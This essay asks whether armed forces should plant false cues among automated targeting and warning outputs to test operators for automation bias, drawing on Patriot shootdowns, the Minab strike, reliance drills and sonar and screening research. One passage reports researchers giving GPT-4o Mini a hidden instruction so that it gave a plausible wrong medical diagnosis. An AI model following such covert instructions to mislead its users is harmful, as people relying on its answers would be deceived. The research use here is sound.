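# Planting false cues in live military operations to test whether operators still check their automated aids

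## What a planted false cue is and why it has been proposed

Many armed forces use automated aids that warn operators of threats, identify objects in sensor data or recommend targets, and leave a person to accept or reject each output. An intelligence analyst, for example, might review 200 target nominations a day from such an aid. Each nomination, or cue, comes with satellite or drone imagery that the analyst should examine before approving it. The aid is almost always right. After six months the log shows some 25,000 decisions, nearly all of them approvals. The analyst's supervisor cannot tell from the log whether the analyst studied every image or stopped opening them in the second month, because the log would look almost the same either way.

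We learn little about whether operators check the aid by waiting for it to make a mistake. If one nomination in 10,000 is a natural error, this analyst will see two or three in those six months. Nobody knows at the time which ones they are, and often nobody finds out later. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, who thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

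A planted false cue is meant to avoid both problems. A tester deliberately makes one of the aid's outputs wrong, shows it among the real ones to an operator who does not know it was planted, and records what the operator does. A message called the reveal then identifies the cue as planted and withdraws it. Because the tester created the error, they know the right answer in advance and can control how many planted errors each operator sees. The result is a catch rate, the share of wrong cues that operators reject or report. Psychologists call such items catch trials, and engineers call them seeded errors.

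The contested version is live injection, which means planting false cues on operational equipment while the crew is doing its real job. Similar ideas exist outside the military, such as a proposal for "reliance drills" that put deliberate errors into an AI system's output to see whether its users notice. There is no public record of an armed force testing a fielded AI targeting aid this way. Most of the evidence comes from sonar, airport screening, medicine, and accidents in which people mistook test or drill signals for real ones, and it applies only partly to targeting aids.

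### Automation bias

The test is meant to detect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's cues, or its lack of them, despite available evidence to the contrary. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms: errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert. It would be an error of commission to approve a grain store as a target because the aid labelled it a missile depot, and an error of omission to pass over a launcher in plain view because the aid drew no box around it.

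High reliability plausibly makes both problems worse. Checking takes effort, and with a good aid it almost never turns up a mistake. After several hundred checks that confirm the aid, skipping the next one looks reasonable, and usually is. If the aid has flagged every launcher so far, its user also learns to treat an unflagged frame as empty. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), offers some experimental support. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. That comparison concerns the steadiness of an aid's accuracy as much as its average level, so it does not show that every increase in accuracy reduces vigilance.

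The habit also becomes harder to detect as the aid improves, because the errors that would expose it become rarer. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a launcher that neither the aid nor the analyst noticed leaves no entry in the log, unlike an approval.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that people whose only function is to approve a machine's actions lose first their attention and then their skill. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that halted so often, with such obscure messages, that operators restarted it by reflex. Six patients received overdoses and three died. The operators formed this habit because the machine constantly stopped for no meaningful reason, which is nearly the opposite of how a reliable aid behaves, but they likewise ended up approving without checking.

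The older military example involves the US Army's Patriot air defence missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That March, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks air-defence radars. The crew fired on the system's recommendation and killed both airmen. In another incident, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. The operator had approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

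In a 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues attribute much of this to the Army's own choices. Doctrine made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The Army had also deployed the batteries expecting heavy missile attack, but according to Brookings, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties.

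The two shootdowns differ in what the crews could have checked. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal did not get through, and the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had little evidence to check the aid against. The operator in the F/A-18 case had information and did not use it. A planted false cue might have exposed a habit of not checking before that shootdown, but it could not have given the Tornado crew the evidence they lacked.

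Crews can also err by disregarding an aid that is right. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. An operator who rejects every cue would catch all the false ones, so a sensible test also records how often operators reject correct cues.

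### What a tester can plant

Some planted cues are much more dangerous than others. The tester can invent an object, such as a radar track in an empty sky or a vehicle on an empty road. If the reveal fails, a crew may fire a missile or turn a ship needlessly. An invented object on land has the coordinates of a real place, so it also endangers anyone living there.

The tester can also put a wrong label on a real object, such as marking an airliner as hostile or a hostile drone as friendly. Because the object is real, a false "hostile" label can get the people on board killed, as unplanted errors by the Patriot missile system did in 2003, and a false "friendly" label can let an attacker through.

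To suppress a warning, the tester holds back an alert that the aid would have given about a real threat, and watches whether the operator notices the threat unaided. This leaves the crew less protected from the moment the test begins, whereas an invented object or a wrong label causes harm only if someone acts on it. The tester also has no false cue to remove from the screen, and revealing the test means giving the real warning late.

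Planted cues also differ in what the operator must do to pass. A planted target is a realistic threat placed in the sensor picture to test detection, and the operator passes by finding it. A planted error is an output of the aid that conflicts with evidence the operator can see. It tests whether the operator checks the aid, and the operator passes by overruling the aid.

An analyst can have one of the two abilities and entirely lack the other. Suppose a tester pastes a convincing image of a launcher into the analyst's feed, and the aid, working normally, draws a box around it. An analyst who approves boxes without looking at the imagery will approve this one and score a hit. If the tester instead leaves the imagery alone and makes the aid label a school bus as a launcher, only an analyst who looks will have grounds to reject the label.

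An invented object can be a planted target or a planted error. It is a planted target if fabricated imagery shows the object, in which case an operator who reports it has done the job properly, and a planted error if the display shows only a box over empty desert. A tester can usefully combine the two by pasting a fake launcher into the imagery and keeping the aid from flagging it. This tests whether operators miss what the aid fails to flag, without holding back a warning about any real threat, although the fake launcher still has to be withdrawn before anyone fires at it.

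A planted false cue tests whether operators check their aid only if they have access to evidence that the cue is wrong. Without that evidence, careful and careless operators will both approve the cue, and the catch rate won't show who checked. Airport screeners have long been tested with pictures of weapons inserted into X-ray images of bags, but those pictures are targets for the screener to find rather than wrong advice from an aid. Success at spotting them is at best indirect evidence of willingness to overrule an aid.

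### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on how military people respond to an aid's errors comes from a survey experiment. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

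Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wing taper, wing tip shape and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, they identified the aircraft, received a recommendation from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right, and also varied whether they described the source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

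The wrong recommendations were planted errors as defined above. In the five easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to prove the advice wrong, and the researchers limited their main analysis to those rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%.

Those figures include trials where the advice was right, so they don't measure how often wrong advice succeeded. A regression limited to wrong AI advice gives adjusted estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. That would put the catch rates at roughly 92% and 82%. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because when a participant's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it, keeping that answer seems to have counted as rejecting the advice.

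Cadets and the public failed to follow correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but the rates are weak evidence of distrust. The researchers themselves caution that participants who did not switch may only have been confident in their first answer. Based on the trial counts, the rates also appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with that answer, so there was nothing to switch.

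The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing, whether the source was an AI or a person. Aids in service are normally described as extensively tested.

It is good news that officers in training can overrule a wrong aid, but their task was very different from that of the analyst with 200 nominations a day. The survey took a median of 12 minutes. About half of the advice was wrong by design, so nobody could learn from experience that the aid was almost always right, which is what supposedly makes operators check less. The design also could not detect omissions. Kahn and colleagues think that training may explain the cadets' advantage but say that they cannot prove it. Cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, although the regression adjusts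 for this. Live injection is one way to find out what a crew does after months with the same aid, which the survey does not show.

### Maven and the school strike at Minab

The best-known aid in current use is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir for the US military. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in the 2026 war at a conference in March. Stanley said that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), Maven had reached Iraq and Syria by December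 2017, and the number of US strikes there that its algorithms have aided remains classified.

Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. It may well have improved since, but those figures cast doubt on the claim that it is "almost always right." If its accuracy is still near 60%, an analyst would encounter dozens of natural errors a day, and there would be little reason to plant more. The argument for planting false cues applies to aids, or to particular tasks, where errors have become rare.

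On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

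The explanations rest largely on unnamed officials, and they conflict. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound probably came from a target list that analysts had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. It remains unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

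Then in September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed over-reliance on AI among a series of preventable failures, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision.

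Whether a planted error could have revealed the problem at Minab depends on which account is right. If reviewers did look, but at old imagery, Minab resembles the Tornado case, and a planted error would have revealed nothing about it. If people approved a recommendation they had the means to question, it resembles the F/A-18 case, and planted errors are meant to detect that habit. Both could be true of different people in the same chain, and outsiders cannot tell until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

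Time pressure also makes a low catch rate harder to interpret. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A reviewer with a few seconds per target may approve a planted error even without trusting the aid. The catch rate would be just as low as if the reviewer had trusted it, but the remedy would be more time or fewer targets, and retraining the reviewer would achieve little.

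## Three answers: plant them in operations, never do so, or do so only under narrow conditions

An armed force that wants to know whether its operators still check a reliable aid has three options. It can plant false cues during live operations. It can rule them out entirely, because crews in combat must be able to take every cue as real. Or it can allow them only when a wrong response cannot lead to action, time is not short and someone can stop the test.

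Most of the published argument comes from work on doctors, welfare officials and airport screeners. The most detailed proposal favours planted errors in general, but it covers the military only in an appendix, where it opposes using them in real operations.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines a person as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively alone. A reliance drill tests for this by deliberately making a real AI system perform worse. Users pass if they notice and reject the planted mistake, and may be over-reliant if they accept it.

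The definition of over-reliance depends on how well the user would have done without the aid. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had little evidence of its own, so it was not clearly over-reliant by that standard.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps. First, the investigators choose a mistake that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. When any error spoils the work, a small one will do. When speed also matters, a quick and roughly right answer may be better than a slow and perfect one, so the investigators have to judge how wrong the advice must be before following it is worse than working alone. If they can't judge this, they can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones operators miss.

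Testers can plant a false cue in a language model's answer by editing it by hand or by giving the model a hidden instruction to mislead. Hunter and colleagues tried the hidden instruction on GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with an exam question about a heart sound. The model normally gave the correct diagnosis, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Under the hidden instruction, it chose a narrowed valve and gave a plausible reason. In a shorter version of the paper, the model explains that humans have three hearts, which shows how easily an automatic method can produce a mistake too obvious to test anyone.

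Next, the investigators assess the risks and weigh them against realism. An unannounced drill during ordinary work shows most accurately how people behave, while a drill in a separate test environment is the safest. The right balance depends on how confident the investigators are that they can end the drill before it does serious harm. They should be less confident when time is short, when decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and when there are few fail-safes. In a hospital where doctors move between routine work and emergencies, a manager could secretly time the drill to avoid emergencies, or some doctors could be allowed to suspend it.

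The investigators then run the drill, check whether anyone followed the bad advice, and correct the consequences. They also watch for less obvious damage. For example, staff may become anxious that they could be tricked at any moment, stop trusting good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. The last step is to correct any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or even withdraw the AI.

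Their worked example is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. The assistant would insert a small but medically important mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand, a rate they offer as an illustration and do not derive. At that rate, an analyst with 200 target nominations a day would meet a planted error about once a week.

The email system would block sending during the drill, and the shorter version adds that it could alert the doctor when they press "send". An attempt to follow the bad advice counts as a failure, so the email never has to reach a patient. Doctors could also suspend the drills when a message was urgent. These safeguards make the example fairly safe, and much of the argument about military use is over whether similar ones are possible there.

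Hunter and colleagues write that drills for military command-and-control operators "must not be conducted in a real-world setting" because the risk is too high, and they say the same of nuclear command and control. In their military example, operators detect and respond to hostile activity with help from an AI system that combines satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. They say the military should instead use a dedicated training environment, and could run each drill for a long time to imitate the sustained vigilance of the real job.

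A long exercise might well reproduce the boredom, but the operators would still know that nobody was going to die. Hunter and colleagues accept that a training environment sacrifices realism. They explain in only one sentence why live military drills are too risky, and they have in mind operators who work in real time. It is unclear whether they would also object to a drill for an analyst who reviews nominations for strikes days away.

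The paper proposes a trial of reliance drills but does not report one. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with deliberate mistakes in one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. The researchers would test whether the third group relied less on bad advice than the second, and whether it had become too sceptical to benefit from good advice.

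Such a trial would test whether drills *change* behaviour, at least for the rest of the hour. It would not show whether someone who catches planted mistakes also catches natural ones, which a commander would want to know before using the catch rate to measure the unit. It would also provide little evidence about people who have used the same aid for months.

### Other proposals to test human overseers

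Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, discuss catch trials as a way to keep human monitors "on their toes". They call the idea particularly promising but want more research on whether it works before anyone recommends it in guidelines. They say that people watch an unreliable system more closely than a reliable one, and that catch trials exploit this by making a dependable system less reliable "by stealth".

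They do not regard this as a real solution. For high-stakes decisions, they would rather divide the work than leave a person monitoring a mostly reliable machine. People would make some of the decisions themselves, and machines would handle only the parts at which they are nearly perfect.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions. These are short tasks built into the work, such as simulated anomalies or questions about a scenario. The paper's example is the weapon images shown to airport screeners.

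*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations. The wording is hard to follow, but organisations would supply the misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI", which sounds more like a test of whether reviewers stand by an objection than of whether they catch a false output.

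Johann Laux, who studies human oversight of AI at Oxford, makes the more general case for testing. Laux said on a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) that an organisation can hand an overseer two sheets of instructions and tick a box, but would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. Laux acknowledged that such testing is slow and costly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it, and they do not propose planting errors.

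None of these writers recommends planting errors in live military operations. The case for doing so extends their arguments about civilian settings and is not the position of an established group.

### The case for live injection

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. A crew in a labelled drill expects something to go wrong and looks for it, so the drill shows whether the crew *can* check the aid, not whether it normally does. A 2000 study by Linda Skitka and others, cited by Zerilli and colleagues, gives some support for this. Participants showed less automation bias when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance, though a later review warned that the result was not conclusive. If the result holds, announced drills will tend to make crews look more careful than they usually are.

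Operational records are a poor substitute for planted cues. Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. Officers accepted its advice 95% of the time, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. Like the approvals in the targeting analyst's log, that figure does not show how many cases anyone really considered.

Automation bias is also hard to prove after a disaster. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove it, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. The investigator must also know the right answer, and for many decisions people disagree about that. Planted false cues would avoid both difficulties, since testers can repeat them and know in advance that they are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier do not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly naturally from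 the obstacles they describe.

Supporters can argue that not testing also puts lives at risk. If twenty analysts each make 25,000 decisions in six months, with an aid that is wrong once in 10,000 cues, they will see about 50 natural errors between them. A unit that catches 90% of these lets five through, and one that catches 20% lets forty through. Their logs would differ by only 35 rejections in half a million decisions, and mistaken rejections of good cues could easily hide the difference. Some of the errors that get through may identify schools or friendly aircraft as targets. Refusing to plant false cues may therefore be more dangerous than planting them.

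Organisations have also deceived people at work to test them. Navies have injected synthetic signals into sonar, airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images, and many companies send their own staff fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues see reliance drills as a generalisation of the fake emails, although they call the parallel imperfect. A crew that becomes too suspicious of missile warnings could lose the ship, whereas an employee who becomes too suspicious of email will probably just annoy some colleagues.

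### The case against it

Warnings are useful in combat because people act on them quickly. If a crew knows that it gets ten planted missile warnings for every real one, the odds are ten to one that the next warning is a test, and a crew member who hesitates is reasoning correctly. Revealing the test afterward does not remove this problem, because the crew has already had to decide.

Zerilli and colleagues raise a version of this worry in a footnote to their otherwise favourable discussion. They write that catch trials might be a bad idea if staff came to think that odd-looking cases were "probably not real". Odd-looking cases are often the ones that most need attention.

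This objection is much stronger against planting invented threats than against planting wrong labels that the operator has time to check. An operator who suspects that a wrong label is a test will reject it, which is the right response even if the suspicion is mistaken, but one who suspects that a missile warning is a test may fail to respond to a real missile. The objection still applies somewhat to labels, because an operator may also mistake a correct label on an unusual object for a test and reject it.

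Opponents also object on moral grounds. When a planted error kills someone, the military has killed them with a statement it knew to be false, whereas a death from a natural error is a failure of the aid and its users. The passengers on a mislabelled airliner, or people living at the coordinates of an invented target, never agreed to take part in the test. Supporters can reply that unmeasured lapses also endanger these people. But the false cue endangers them as soon as it appears on the screen, while the test helps them only if it reveals a lapse and the force makes a lasting correction.

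Airlines already work under a similar ban. International aviation standards forbid them to simulate emergencies or abnormal situations in flight with passengers on board, so crews practise for events such as engine failures in simulators or on flights without passengers. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, also moved its testing off the live warning system.

The airline rule applies only partly to targeting aids. Simulating an emergency in the air may mean throttling back a working engine, which is more dangerous in itself than showing someone a false label. Airlines also have very good simulators and know fairly well which failures their crews need to practise. And the rule lets the same crew practise in the same aircraft once the passengers have left, so it restricts exposing bystanders to the exercise more than it restricts using real equipment. People who would permit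 live injection under conditions can therefore cite the rule too.

Hunter and colleagues object to live military drills because they consider the risk too high, so a dependable way of stopping a false cue might answer their objection. A strict opponent would still object, because even a false cue that could never cause a shot would teach the crew that its own side sometimes puts lies on the display.

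### The conditional view

The middle position is that the danger depends on the job. The doctors' email drill meets all three conditions set out at the start, because the system holds the email back, most messages can wait, and the doctor can suspend the drill. These conditions follow closely from the factors Hunter and colleagues want investigators to weigh, but applying them to live military work goes beyond anything the researchers endorse.

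A Patriot crew with seconds to decide whether to fire would plainly have too little time to be told that a cue was false before acting on it. The best military candidate is probably an analyst reviewing nominations for strikes that are still days away. The system could hold each approval for an hour, the analyst could be told about the false cue within that hour, and a test controller following operations could cancel the test if the unit became busy. The analyst would be doing the real job with the real aid and would not know beforehand which cue was false.

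Even there, it is hard to be sure that a wrong response cannot lead to action. If the school compound in Minab came from a decades-old target list, as one account has it, an entry can remain on a list after everyone has forgotten how it got there. If someone copied a planted nomination into another database before the reveal, it could become a real target years later. A delay before the strike therefore helps only if every copy is identified as planted.

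Supporters of wider testing complain instead that the conditions exclude the crews whose lapses are most dangerous. A unit could find that its analysts catch 95% of planted errors when they have an hour for each one, and still learn very little about an air defence crew that has ten seconds. Someone who holds the conditional view has to either leave the faster crews untested or test them in training.

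Opponents may doubt that the conditions would hold in a real war. A quiet desk can become busy in minutes, and an exception that began with analysts could spread to other crews once the equipment for planting cues was in place. There is no direct evidence for this prediction about how institutions behave, but it explains why someone might prefer a complete ban even while agreeing that a particular test would be safe.

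### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer:

- **Does the test work?** If operators who catch planted cues are no better at catching natural errors, and the tests do not keep people checking, there is no benefit to set against the risk.
- **Can anything reliably stop a false cue before someone acts on it?** The conditional view depends on this most heavily. A strict opponent would object either way.
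- **What do false cues do to crews?** They might make operators more careful, or make them slow to believe a real warning. A small rise in the catch rate could be a bad exchange for a few seconds' hesitation under attack.
- **Could an enemy or an insider exploit the means of planting cues?** Testers would need a way to put false information on an operational display, and other people might find a use for it.
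- **Would safer methods serve as well?** Live injection has to reveal something that labelled drills, shadow mode or a closer study of real decisions would miss. If it does not, even a small risk is hard to justify.

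## Whether planted signals keep people checking: sonar, airport screening and AI advice

Supporters want planted cues to measure how carefully operators check, and many also hope that operators will keep checking if they expect planted cues. Each of these uses needs its own evidence. An airport could score its screeners accurately without making any of them more attentive. Similarly, if a planted signal made a bored sonar operator more alert, that would not show who would have missed a real submarine.

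In most of the research, people search for planted targets without an automated aid. This research is therefore better evidence that planted signals can hold people's attention than that they make them more willing to overrule a machine.

### Why people on watch miss signals

During the Second World War, well-trained, motivated British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to find out why. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second and had to report double steps, which came 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour session. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on how tank crews keep watch, the volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later researchers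 found a similar decline in many other tasks, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

Psychologists often analyse these results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is poor sensitivity, meaning the observer cannot tell signals from noise. The other is a strict criterion, meaning the observer wants strong evidence before reporting anything. In many experiments sensitivity hardly changed during the watch, but the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of other events.

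A strict criterion is often reasonable, because when real signals are very rare, most faint blips are noise. In the theory, the best criterion rises in proportion to the odds against a signal. But people misjudge those odds. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes a "vicious circle" in which an observer who misses a signal concludes that signals are rarer than they are, becomes stricter, and misses more. Planted signals might break the circle by keeping observers expecting something to appear. An analyst who has never caught the aid making a mistake is in a similar position, except that the rare event is an error by the aid.

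A rival theory is that a monotonous task lowers the observer's general alertness, so almost any extra stimulation should help. The planted signal has to pass for a real one if expectation matters most, but if alertness matters most, an obvious fake should work nearly as well and nobody would need to deceive the crew.

### Artificial signals in the laboratory

Researchers had tested both kinds by the 1960s. In an experiment published by R. T. Wilkinson in 1964 and summarised by Reece, people listened to tones against background noise and had to tell half-second tones from 0.37-second ones. Each listener did three one-hour sessions with only real signals and two under one of the other conditions. Most of the other conditions added 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, with full, partial or no feedback on performance. Another added 40 clearly different tones, with full feedback.

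Listeners detected more of the real signals when Wilkinson added identical artificial ones, and even more when the added signals were the different tones. Feedback also helped. Listeners raised more false alarms in the sessions with artificial signals. The result for the different tones favours the alertness theory, or at least shows that a planted signal can be useful without being a convincing fake.

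A US Army study got the opposite result. For *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (1963), Bergum and Lehr sat National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas, in soundproof booths facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit one after another, and the trainees pressed a button whenever one failed to light. These failures were the real signals, and they came 12 times an hour for two and a quarter hours. One group of 20 trainees saw only the real signals. Two more groups also had to respond to a bright false signal in the centre of the display, six times an hour in one group and 12 in the other. Another group had to switch off a loud tone six times an hour.

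The three groups that received false signals did no better than the trainees who received none, and tended to do slightly worse. Bergum and Lehr thought that obvious false signals had given the trainees a second task. In earlier studies that found a benefit, some of the false signals had been indistinguishable from real ones, so to the person watching they were the same as additional real signals.

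These two experiments used different senses, tasks and kinds of feedback, so they do not show which theory is right. Most of the other studies that Reece reviews are favourable. In a 1965 experiment, Budin found that a few dummy signals steadied performance but a large number made the decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) found no significant difference in average performance between groups with and without artificial signals. Reece thinks this may be because some groups got them only once every half hour. In a second experiment, Reece increased the share of artificial signals as the session went on, and the usual decline disappeared.

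If one planted signal every half hour is too few to help, that is a problem for live injection. At one planted error per thousand outputs, the rate in Hunter and colleagues' email example, an analyst would see one only about once a week. Errors this rare might still influence an analyst who knows about the tests and does not want to fail one, but this would work differently from stimulation during a dull watch.

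Bergum and Lehr also found that supervision worked much better than false signals. They told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would look in from time to time. The visitor came about four times in the session, stayed until at least one signal had appeared, and pointed out any the trainee missed. These trainees detected far more signals than the unsupervised group, and the gap was wider than the one rest breaks had produced in an earlier experiment. Which of the two men came made no significant difference.

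Being watched may therefore explain part of the benefit in studies that combine planted signals with feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1969 study by Klinger in which having a second person in the room improved performance only when that person could see how well the first was doing. Psychologists have still not settled whether feedback helps by informing people or by motivating them. Diaz and Hancock recently ran an experiment on this question, reported in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*. In the Fort Bliss studies, feedback without a visiting officer had no significant effect.

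### Injected signals on sonar

Sonar comes closest to a military version of the same problem. Passive sonar operators listen for noise from other vessels and watch it on a display. *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, a 2007 Canadian defence review by Arrabito, Abel and Lam, reports watches of 8 to 12 hours on ships and submarines, and days or weeks without a single target. Operators also usually get no feedback, so nobody may ever know if one of them misses a faint submarine.

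The main study is Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback*. In four experiments, they injected artificial targets into a sonar display and told the people watching how they had done. The time taken to detect a target, the main measure, fell markedly in all four. The differences were statistically significant and large enough to matter in operations, and they generally grew the longer people had been on watch, which is when help is most needed.

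Mackie and colleagues report that the increased signal rate alone did not account for the improvement. More common signals are easier to find, even for operators who are no more attentive than before, but these operators also spent significantly more time looking at the search display. They became readier to report a possible target, and in the signal detection analysis they also detected targets more efficiently, so they were not just reporting more often.

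The operators raised modestly more false alarms, but the researchers judged this tolerable given how much faster people found targets. The operators also quickly recognised and reported most of these alarms as false. A fifth experiment repeated the benefits with trained sonar operators on prototype displays for an advanced system, which addresses the usual worry that results from novices may not apply to trained staff.

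This is good evidence that injection with feedback can keep people looking at a display. It does not separate the effect of the injected signals from that of the feedback, which matters because feedback on labelled drills or on real decisions would involve no deception. The harm from any added false alarms also depends heavily on what happens after them. A sonar operator who reports a doubtful contact can usually go on listening. If an analyst wrongly rejects a correct target nomination, a real launcher may survive to fire, and an air defence crew that wrongly doubts a warning may have no time to reconsider.

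It is unclear whether any navy has injected signals during an operational watch to keep its crew alert. In 1965 the U.S. Naval Submarine Medical Center's *The NSMC Sonar Operator Alertness Research Apparatus* described portable equipment for studying sonar operators, especially aboard submarines under way. The Navy clearly wanted to study vigilance at sea, but this doesn't show that it made planted targets a routine part of watches. Four decades later, Arrabito and colleagues listed signal injection among techniques that researchers had explored in controlled laboratory experiments. They thought its usefulness in operations was yet to be determined.

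In *The Watching*, a review for the US research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) accepts that false signals can reduce the decline in vigilance but calls them "akin to crying wolf". Gawron also worries that they can give operators a wrong idea of the state of the system. The review also cites a 1979 experiment with a simulated radar display in which irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect the real ones.

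Gawron also doubts one of the original reasons for planting signals, the assumption that monitoring is hard because it is too unstimulating. Later research by Warm, Dember and Hancock found that people experience it as mentally demanding and frustrating. If so, more signals may add to a tired operator's load, and a rest might do more good. In the Fort Bliss experiments, ten-minute breaks kept performance nearly constant over 90 minutes of monitoring.

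### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports routinely plant targets during real work, which navies are not known to do. The technique is called threat image projection. Software picks an item from a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, and draws it at a random position in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, so that the bag appears to the screener to contain it. It does this for perhaps 1% to 4% of bags.

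A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again without the item, because the real bag might still contain something dangerous. If it was not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. When a screener passes a bag with a fictional weapon, the system records a miss. The hit rate is the share of fictional items that the screener reports.

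Screeners know that the airport does this, but not which bags it will use. The method therefore deceives them only about a particular image, whereas live injection would presumably hide the test itself. It is also unusually safe, because a correct response to a fictional weapon usually leads only to a second look at a bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how well this method measures a screener's ability. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners. The software was set to put one in 2.9% of bags.

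A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some fictional items are much easier to spot than others. The researchers wanted to know how many items it takes for the luck to even out. They repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether those who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gives an estimate of reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation comes from these differences and 30% from chance.

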